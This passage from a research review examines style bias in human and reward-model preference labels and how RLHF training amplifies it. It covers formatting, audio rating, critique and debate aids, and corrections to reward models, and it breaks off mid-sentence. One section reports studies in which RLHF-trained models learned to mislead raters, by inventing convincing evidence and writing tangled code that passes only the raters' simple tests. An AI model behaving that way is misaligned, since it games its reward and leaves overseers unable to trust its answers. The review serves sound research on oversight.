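If raters can't ignore style, a project can try to remove it from what they see, most simply by stripping out headings, bold type and bullet points. In a small test in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people judged the same 30 pairs of answers and chose the formatted one 57% of the time. With only 60 votes, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the result is compatible with no preference. Four of five AI judges preferred the formatted answer by 17 to 40 points more than the people did.

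Stripping formatting may therefore help AI judges more than it helps people. It also doesn't control for length, whose coefficient in the LMSYS audit was about ten times as large as that of headings or bold type. Stripping can make answers harder to check, too. For instance, it turns a table of drug doses into a run of numbers in which a mistake is easy to miss.

A language model can go further and rewrite both answers in the same neutral style. This can remove differences in register and tone, but also information that raters need. Suppose the only evidence that a herbal tablet interacts with a blood thinner is two case reports. One answer says the tablet may interact with the drug, and the other says it does. If both rewrites say it does, raters can no longer reward the answer that described the evidence honestly. Even when Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, 40% of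 the models' paraphrases changed it.

Rewriting can also repair mistakes. Tripathi and colleagues told their rewriting model not to correct false information. Without such an instruction, a model might fix a wrong dose in one answer. Raters could then prefer that answer, and the project would record their vote for the original, which still has the wrong dose. Neutral rewriting would also erase dialect, so the project couldn't learn from the votes how people judge it.

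These studies did not measure whether neutral rewriting makes human votes more accurate. A team could test this by using questions with an answer key and showing some raters the original answers and others the rewrites. The rewrites are useful if raters who see them choose the correct answer more often in pairs where the wrong answer was originally more polished, and no less often in other pairs. As with matched pairs, people should check each rewrite against the original.

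### Reading answers aloud

Audio removes visible formatting and prevents raters from judging length at a glance. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two answers each from PRISM and had a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. They randomly assigned people to read or listen, and kept 94 after attention checks. About nine readers and nine listeners scored each answer from 1 to 100.

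Longer answers got higher scores in both groups, but the same increase in length came with a gain of 4.92 points in text and 3.52 in audio. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Listeners may not have judged better than readers. The researchers used existing answers and did not vary length separately from content, so some of the preference for longer answers may have been justified, and listeners could have missed useful detail. When people explained their choices, readers mentioned "detail" more often than listeners did, while listeners more often mentioned "user" and "help".

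Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. They agreed more when preferences were strong. Disagreement was especially common when the prompt made sense only with the earlier conversation, which both groups read as text. Without an answer key, we can't tell which group was right more often.

Audio also takes longer to rate, at an average of 136 seconds per pair compared with 79 for text, and it is unsuitable for code or large tables. Listeners had to hear the answers one after the other, so Broukhim and colleagues presented the text answers in sequence as well, and both groups scored the second answer higher.

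Listening also leaves the wording unchanged, so raters can still respond to register, and the voice adds another cue. In smaller follow-ups, the effect of length varied with the synthetic voice and was near zero when people also heard the earlier conversation. The guise studies suggest that accent could matter too, but Broukhim and colleagues did not test different accents.

### Choosing which answers to compare

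A project may be able to avoid some style differences when it generates the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the related problem that raters can't express a preference for something none of the answers offers. When they sampled four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write all four answers at once, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

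The same method could produce answers that differ in content but share a layout, length and tone, but only if the prompt asked for this explicitly. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, and making the answers more diverse in one respect did not make them alike in others. Movva and colleagues later found that answers in paragraphs did far worse in this dataset than answers with bullet points.

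### Asking raters to explain their choices

Many projects ask raters to justify their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if they were asked to justify a choice they hadn't made. Fifty people recruited through Prolific read pairs of model answers, chose the better answer in each pair, and explained the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

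Explanations for swapped answers were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. In one case, a rater chose a cautious answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that confidently called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Someone reading only the explanation would conclude that the rater had preferred the confident answer.

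The result doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page did not show the two answers together, and people may have trusted the website over their own memory. Some explanations matched the person's original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

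The experiment does count against using raters' explanations as evidence that they have no style bias. Someone who chose an answer for its headings can sincerely write that it was more accurate. Explanations can still describe real features of an answer, and in Community Alignment they matched the features discovered by Movva and colleagues more often than chance would predict. But raters could also produce that match by choosing an answer for some other reason and then describing its features.

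Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, although the experiment did not test this. A project can also ask for reasons that somebody can verify, such as "the other one names the wrong artery" rather than "it is more accurate", which could describe either answer. If both answers stay on the screen, raters can point to the words that decided their choice. But a rater who doesn't know which artery is right would have to look it up before giving such a reason.

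## Giving raters the means to check an answer

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true can judge it only by its wording and layout. Helping raters check claims should therefore weaken style bias, even if nobody mentions style to them.

In the worked example of the matched-pair test, raters who were right on 55% of plain pairs were predicted to choose a plain correct answer over a polished wrong one only 40% of the time. If looking things up raised their accuracy on plain pairs to 75%, they would be predicted to choose the plain correct answer 62% of the time, even if they liked polish as much as before.

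Researchers have tested only half of this argument. The experiments below measured whether an aid made people more accurate, but they didn't vary how polished the answers were, so they can't show directly that better checking reduces the effect of style.

Some evidence suggests that people who can't check an answer go by how it sounds. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people how they had judged claims that came with an explanation from ChatGPT. Many replied that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that people had got right less than half the time in a pilot. Participants who saw an answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right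 ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. Choosing such questions favours plausible errors, so the gap isn't typical, but raters need the most help with questions like these.

### What raters read before they choose

An aid for checking answers can't help with a sentence that the rater never reads. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text except under the mouse pointer and recorded what people uncovered. Their 300 participants each compared ten pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

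Participants skipped more words as an answer went on, an average of about 22 in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. A fluent opening could therefore decide a rater's vote before they reach a mistake in the last paragraph. Participants went back to text they had already read in 54% of trials. They returned to the chosen answer in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%, and the chosen answer was usually the last one they revisited. de Langis and colleagues think people were confirming their choice, which is a poor way to find faults in the chosen answer.

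The study had no answer key, so it measured agreement between raters instead of accuracy. Re-reading was more common when raters agreed, while slow reading and switching between the two answers were more common when they disagreed. Raters uncovered the text with a mouse, which is slower than normal reading and may have encouraged skipping. The researchers suggest asking a comprehension question about the later part of each answer, which would at least give raters a reason to read that far.

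### Time and pay

People read slowly when a pair is hard to judge as well as when they are careful, so time spent is weak evidence of a good label. Paying for accuracy is more direct, but it has not worked well.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI's extractions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants could earn £0.75 on top of the £1.95 payment by finishing among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better in a regression that adjusted for other factors.

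Some participants also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They reported fewer errors, so they missed more real ones but flagged fewer correct figures as wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click, and the regression showed no difference. The tendency to under-report errors was therefore weak and did not make the labels worse overall.

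If a rating form asks for evidence only from raters who report an error, reporting nothing takes less work. Asking for equal effort whichever way the rater votes would avoid this. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

Participants' understanding mattered far more than the money they could earn. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions of different types of emission, even though those definitions were on every screen.

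Larger bonuses may not do much either. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid British freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 difficult questions in medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Freelancers in a later wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer, but accuracy in the comparison group was 74% in both waves. The researchers didn't assign people to waves at random and also changed the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

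### Sources and search

Source documents give a rater some of the missing knowledge. Si and colleagues tested this using claims about Wikipedia articles, written to fool readers. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims. Those with no help were right 59% of the time, while those who received the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs were right 73% of the time and took about two and a half minutes per claim. People who instead received a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same paragraphs were right about as often (74%) and took only one minute per claim, but they were much less accurate when the explanation was wrong.

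A larger experiment from Google DeepMind used a more realistic task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Everyone could search the web, and some also had an AI assistant that split the sentence into claims, searched for evidence, quoted it, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the analysis covered the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident.

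People working alone were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. Showing them the assistant's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement. Search results without the quotations made no detectable difference, so the benefit seems to have come from showing raters the relevant passage.

The quotations no longer helped when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then had more practice. The raters' unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Weaker raters may have dropped out in the meantime, but a project that plans to keep its raters for months should still test an aid on experienced ones before paying for it.

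Letting people search for themselves is a less reliable remedy. Recchia and colleagues showed their freelancers GPT-4's answer to each question, told them that such answers were usually but not always right, and asked them to research the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the freelancers answered 74% correctly after their research. Searching made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, probably because they took support for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion.

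Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Their average score was similar, at 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, and two scored lower than nearly all of those 106. The group is too small to show that raters should research a question before reading the answers, but this would be easy to test.

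A rater who compares two answers is in a somewhat better position than these freelancers, because a disagreement between the answers shows where to look. The evidence supports giving that rater a few quotations on the disputed point, without a verdict. The answers' own citations can't replace these quotations, because raters may reward an answer for citing sources without checking that the sources support the claim.

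### Checking one claim at a time

A rater who sees only one sentence can't be swayed by the headings around it, so splitting an answer into claims should remove some polish as well as make the facts easier to check. Jain and colleagues used single sentences for a different reason, to make a reliable answer key easier to build, and didn't compare this with rating whole answers. They found that showing raters the assistant's quotations together with its claim-by-claim reasoning gave no significant gain over giving them no help.

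Raters in the two main rounds of that study got through only about 25 and 14 sentences per hour. At those speeds, one person would need between 48 and 85 minutes to check every sentence in two ten-sentence answers, whereas the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made a side-by-side choice in about two minutes. Checking only the claims on which the answers differ would save much of that time.

Raters' small errors also accumulate. If a rater judges each sentence correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of passing every sentence of a correct 10-sentence answer is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For a correct 20-sentence answer, it is 12%. Using several raters per sentence would reduce these false alarms but cost several times as much.

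The project then has to turn the verdicts into a preference, which can reintroduce length bias. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes four, all true. Counting true claims favours the longer answer, while counting false claims, or taking the share that are true, favours the shorter one. None of these rules accounts for how serious the false claim is, and if it's a drug dose, the nine true claims hardly matter.

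### Critiques written by a model

A project can give raters a model's list of possible faults in an answer instead of sources. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI paper on this idea, describes models trained to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead.

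Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors hid bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, which provided an answer key. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than they did.

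Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. According to OpenAI, another contractor preferred the assisted review more than 60% of the time. This preference rate is less informative than the count of hidden bugs, because a preference between two reviews is open to the same biases as a preference between two answers.

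The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24% of the time judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. These answers had no answer key either, so the critiques may have convinced some reviewers of faults that weren't there.

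### Two models arguing opposite sides

Debate is meant to protect the rater from one-sided help. Two models argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. This is appealing when style is a concern because the same model can write both sides at the same length, so fluency gives little clue to which answer is right.

Early results on debate depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further, but raters of ordinary answers seldom have to judge claims about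 a text hidden from them.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single model that argued for one side, and their accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

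The percentages imply that only 92 people were in the main debate group, so its final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% before any discussion, which is firmer evidence of a modest benefit. Discussion added almost nothing, but taking a vote among people who had read the same debate raised accuracy to 62.5%.

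Other experiments, in which people saw arguments for both answers, are less encouraging. In the Google DeepMind study, one group saw two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This group did no better than people without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only search results and quotations. Si and colleagues found that showing arguments for both sides was no better than showing the Wikipedia paragraphs. In an earlier study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people asked a chatbot about hard questions, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it did on the questions the chatbot had got wrong.

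These results are compatible if debate mainly helps people who have little other information. Someone who can read the relevant passage gains less from hearing two models argue about it. The number of rounds may matter too, since the unsuccessful versions gave each side only one turn.

Debate also assumes that exactly one side is right. When both answers to a prompt are correct, a model that has to attack one of them will exaggerate a small fault or invent one, so the form should let raters say that neither answer has a factual error.

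### When the help is wrong

The main objection to giving raters critiques and explanations is that these are also fluent, confident text. A rater who can't check the answer may not be able to check the critique either, and the bias then moves from the answer to the critique. Two of the experiments separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The figures are people's accuracy without and with help.

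| Source | Help | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Explanation with a verdict | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |
| Si and colleagues | Wikipedia paragraphs | 61% → 79% | 49% → 54% |
| Jain and colleagues | Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 71% → 86% | 62% → significantly lower |
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64% |

The objection holds for verdicts with reasons attached. People given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no help, and worse than chance. The objection doesn't hold for source text, which helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The Google DeepMind interface warned raters in several places that the assistant could mislead them, but the warnings didn't solve the problem.

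One could still argue for explanations as models improve. In the figures from Si and colleagues, an explanation beats the paragraphs by 8 points when the AI is right and loses by 19 when it is wrong, so explanations do better on average if the AI is wrong less than 8/(8 + 19) ≈ 30% of the time. The AI was wrong 22% of the time in 2023, and a current model would be wrong less often.

For preference labels, though, it matters which mistakes remain. If the helper resembles the model that wrote the answers, it will tend to miss the errors that model makes. Raters who follow it will then all mislabel the same pairs, and filtering for agreement won't catch those labels. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

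People who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone, but more than people who worked without it, so they must have accepted some of its mistakes. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. CriticGPT had learned from contractors' overall ratings of critiques, which reflected style as well as accuracy. A critic trained this way could learn to sound convincing for the same reason the original model did.

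A more capable adviser doesn't necessarily make raters more accurate. Recchia and colleagues report that in the 2024 debate study by Khan and colleagues, judges with a single adviser agreed with it more often as it became more capable. Their accuracy fell because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Bias in the Loop*, people with favourable views of AI missed more of the planted errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their views. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI less when they had to commit to their own answer before seeing its advice. Committing first may not be enough, because the freelancers who became overconfident in GPT-4's wrong answers had also recorded their own estimates beforehand.

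None of these experiments varied how the help was written. A project could test this by giving some raters a wrong critique as rough notes and others the same critique in polished prose. If the polished version misleads more raters, the bias toward polish also applies to critiques.

### When no available rater can check

Some answers are too hard for any rater a project can hire to check, even with sources and time. Adding raters then makes the verdict less accurate. Suppose five people vote independently on a question. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, like the participants who had to apply the emissions definitions, the majority is right only 18% of the time.

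A project could also keep only confident judgements. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, though keeping only those judgements meant discarding 72% of the total. But the freelancers' research raised their confidence in wrong answers too, so a project would have to use questions with an answer key to test whether its own raters are more accurate when they are more confident.

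Dividing the work between people and an AI can also help. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. When the researchers replaced its verdict on the 280 least certain sentences with the majority vote of people who had seen its quotations, accuracy rose to 91.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well and because people did better than the AI on the sentences they received. Either condition may not hold on harder material. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of a debate were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

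Stronger models will probably make this situation more common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games, in which a weaker system tries to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. The supervisors were models, so the results may differ for people.

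When neither a rater nor a computer can check an answer, the rating form needs an option like "Can't confidently assess", which Jain and colleagues gave their raters. Raters who can't verify a proof can still say which version they found easier to follow, and the project can store that preference as a rating of clarity.

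## What training does with biased labels, and how to correct it

Better raters and better aids can reduce style bias in preference labels, but some will remain. How much harm it does depends on training. Because training searches for the highest-scoring answers, a small bonus for polish can determine which answer it selects in most cases.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

In the harder worked example of the matched-pair test, raters chose the correct answer 55% of the time and the polished one 65% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels exactly gives correctness a weight of 0.20 and polish a weight of 0.62. Suppose a language model writes four types of answer equally often, and best-of-N sampling (here N = 4) draws four answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

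| Answer | Reward | Share of all answers | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 0.82 | 25% | 68% |
| Polished and wrong | 0.62 | 25% | 25% |
| Plain and correct | 0.20 | 25% | 6% |
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 25% | 0.4% |

A plain answer wins only if all four answers are plain, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time. Selection therefore raises the share of polished answers from 50% to 94%, but raises the share of correct answers only to 74%. Rewarding correctness alone would have raised that share to 94%.

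Only the order of the rewards matters here, so a polish weight of 0.21 would do the same damage as one of 0.62. If correctness has the larger weight, as it did when raters spotted 80% of errors, the two percentages swap, so 94% of winners are correct and 74% are polished.

The bias can do more harm on hard questions. If 10% of answers are correct, and half of all answers are polished as before, a reward for correctness alone would raise accuracy to 34%, while the biased reward would raise it to only 21%.

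RLHF shifts the model's probabilities instead of picking single winners. In the standard formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also use, the ideal result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

The setting β controls how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour. In the example, the odds of a polished answer become e^(0.62/β) and the odds of a correct one e^(0.20/β). With β = 1, the trained model writes polished answers 65% of the time and correct ones 55% of the time, matching the raters' rates. With β = 0.25, which allows more change, the figures rise to 92% and 69%.

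*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training makes a trait more common if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among answers with the trait than among those without it. The exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards, so a trait can spread even if answers with it score slightly lower on average, as long as enough of them score near the top.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training with a reward model that favours long answers. The average answer from one small model grew from 274 words to 331, and the share that an AI judge called needlessly wordy rose from 53% to 74%. The judge's quality score rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. A second model's answers grew from 301 words to 318.

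### The same matched answers, judged by people and by models

A reward model may copy a bias from its labels or develop one of its own. To find out which happens, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same matched pairs of responses to people and to models. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

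For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer to each, add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues had recommended. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Most judges were paid participants with experience of AI tasks, but the pairs for vagueness needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference labels.

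| Feature added | Reward models chose that version | People chose that version |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen. It averaged +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to choose answers with more of these features, while people leaned slightly against them.

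General-purpose models used as judges had some of the same faults. They chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did.

### Whether the fault lies with the raters or the reward model

The two correlations average over features that behave differently, so although they seem to show that the raters aren't the source of the bias, that may not hold for every feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. In the matched pairs, people also preferred answers with lists, and the reward models scored them higher. The models therefore seem to have learned a real human preference for lists. This preference isn't necessarily an error, since the participants had to say which response they preferred, not which was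 more accurate.

Answers with jargon won 54.4% of the training pairs where only one answer had it, but when two versions of an answer differed only in jargon, people rejected the jargon version about four times out of five. This is probably because technical terms often accompany expert knowledge in ordinary answers. A rater can pick the better answer every time, for good reasons, and still produce labels in which jargon is correlated with winning. A reward model trained on those labels cannot learn from them that people would have preferred the same answer in plain words.

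The reward models' error was that they showed almost no preference for or against jargon (47.5%), while people disliked it. The result is also evidence against the simple explanation that raters reward whatever sounds educated.

Much of the bias comes from the response pairs that raters saw. If length, jargon and good content usually occur together in those pairs, more careful rating won't teach the model to tell them apart, but training on pairs that differ in only one of them might.

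The comparison has several limitations. The people who judged the matched pairs did not produce the training labels, and a collection assembled from several datasets may include labels that models produced. The rewrites could also be extreme. In the paper's own example, exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis", a phrase few people would want in an answer about health. The researchers who judged vagueness, one of the two features with the largest disagreement, knew what they were testing.

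People also disagreed with each other. A majority needed two of three votes, so the lowest possible agreement score was 67%, and the score for length was only 72%. Another person would often have disagreed with those majorities too, so not all of the 39.4% is due to reward model error. The test had no answer key, so it can't show how often either group preferred a wrong answer.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead raters

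A biased reward could also teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. People given the story had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote. Participants earned more money for correct judgements on both tasks.

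The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

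| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on questions and 18 on programs, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The rise did not come from raters making less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

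After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the original model had sometimes argued for both choices. The trained programming model used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had trouble reading its code and relied on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. These faults involve persuasion and presentation but have little to do with headings or bold type.

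Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two problems in the question-answering task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program gave the language model only roughly the first 480. By GPT-4o's judgement, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two choices and the argument but none of the story, so it had no way to identify the right answer.

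Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped, for the reward model trained on Arena votes. They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, according to the version on ICLR Blogposts.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they shortened and withheld the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story evidently mattered a great deal, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original fall entirely to the missing text. That is more than this test supports, because with the newer model and new prompts the fall disappeared even though the text was still missing.

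Wen and colleagues replied that they set the limits deliberately and withheld the story to imitate the situation of real raters, who can't check a long document in the time they have. They also argued that common training software shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories still face the problem. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

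The criticism is persuasive on the main point. The paper presents its method as standard and doesn't mention the shortened stories. The reward model also had less information than the raters it stood in for, who had three minutes with the story. Raters may realistically lack time to check an answer, but that doesn't explain why the model writing the answer should be unable to read the story.

People did approve more wrong answers from those trained models, and that measurement still stands. More than a quarter of the repaired model's answers were still wrong, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether those wrong answers were more or less convincing than before. Better accuracy would not settle this, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining wrong answers become more misleading.

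They didn't retrain the programming model either. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that misled people. The experiment is best read as evidence of what a model can learn when neither it nor the reward model can distinguish true from false, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

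### Adding counterexamples to the training data

*SteerRM* (2026) sorts corrections for reward models into those that change the training and those that adjust the scores afterwards. The most direct way to change the training is to add pairs in which only the rejected answer has the suspect feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which both answers lacked a feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. In the jargon pairs, for example, a plain good answer was preferred to a jargon-filled bad one. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them.

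The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The gap between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to +11.0 |
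| Sycophancy | +3.8 points | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 points | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clearly larger than chance would explain. Disagreement may have grown for lists and sycophancy, where the reward models had not chosen the altered version more often than people did.

In every pair this method adds, only the rejected answer has the feature, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. That is reasonable for vagueness, which hardly ever helps. But people wanted lists, and a reward model that has learned to penalise them will mark down a numbered set of steps for resetting a router along with a pointless list. Adding the feature to both answers, or to the preferred answer as often as the rejected one, should train the model to ignore it instead.

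### Balancing the data

A project can also rebalance the pairs it already has. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one answer with a list and one without, and the answer with the list wins 655 times, as in the Skywork sample. Dropping 310 of those wins at random leaves 345 wins for each kind of answer, so the presence of a list no longer predicts the winner. Giving each list win a weight of 345/655, or about 0.53, has the same effect without discarding any pairs.

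Balancing the labels so that answers with lists win half the time is right only if lists are unrelated to quality. Suppose answers with lists tend to have better content, so that a rater who ignored layout would pick them 60% of the time. Forcing that rate down to 50% changes the log-odds of a list winning by ln(40/60) = −0.41. A reward model that can recognise good content will then subtract 0.41 from the score of every answer with a list, which is a bias the raters didn't have.

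A less crude published method, RRM, builds extra pairs from answers already in the dataset, so that features which predict the winner regardless of the prompt stop doing so.

Liu and colleagues compared an adapted version of RRM with their own counterfactual pairs and with their method, BiasReducer, on five reward models. The figures are the average share of pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher.

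| Correction | RM-Bench, hard pairs | Arena style conflicts | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

Each hard pair in RM-Bench contains a correct answer in a plainer style and a wrong answer in a more elaborate one. JudgeBiasBench tests superficial qualities such as length and assertiveness. The researchers applied the two rival methods to reward models that were already trained instead of training new ones, which may understate what those methods can do.

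### Subtracting style from the score

The cheapest correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

corrected reward = reward − g × amount of the style feature

Arena's style control makes a similar correction to its rankings. The value of g can come from a regression or a guess. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compares its own method with a simple length penalty that subtracts 0.001 for each character, so an answer that is 500 characters longer loses half a point more.

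In the best-of-four example, subtracting exactly 0.62 from the score of every polished answer restores accuracy to 94%, and half the winners are polished. Selection turns a small error in g into a large change in the share of polished winners. If g is 0.70, polish carries a penalty of 0.08, and only 26% of the winners are polished. If g is 0.50, 74% are. In both cases 94% of the winners are still correct, because correctness has a larger weight than the remaining bias. An imperfect correction can therefore protect accuracy, at least when polish and correctness are unrelated.

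In real answers they often are related, and so are different features of style. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty increased:

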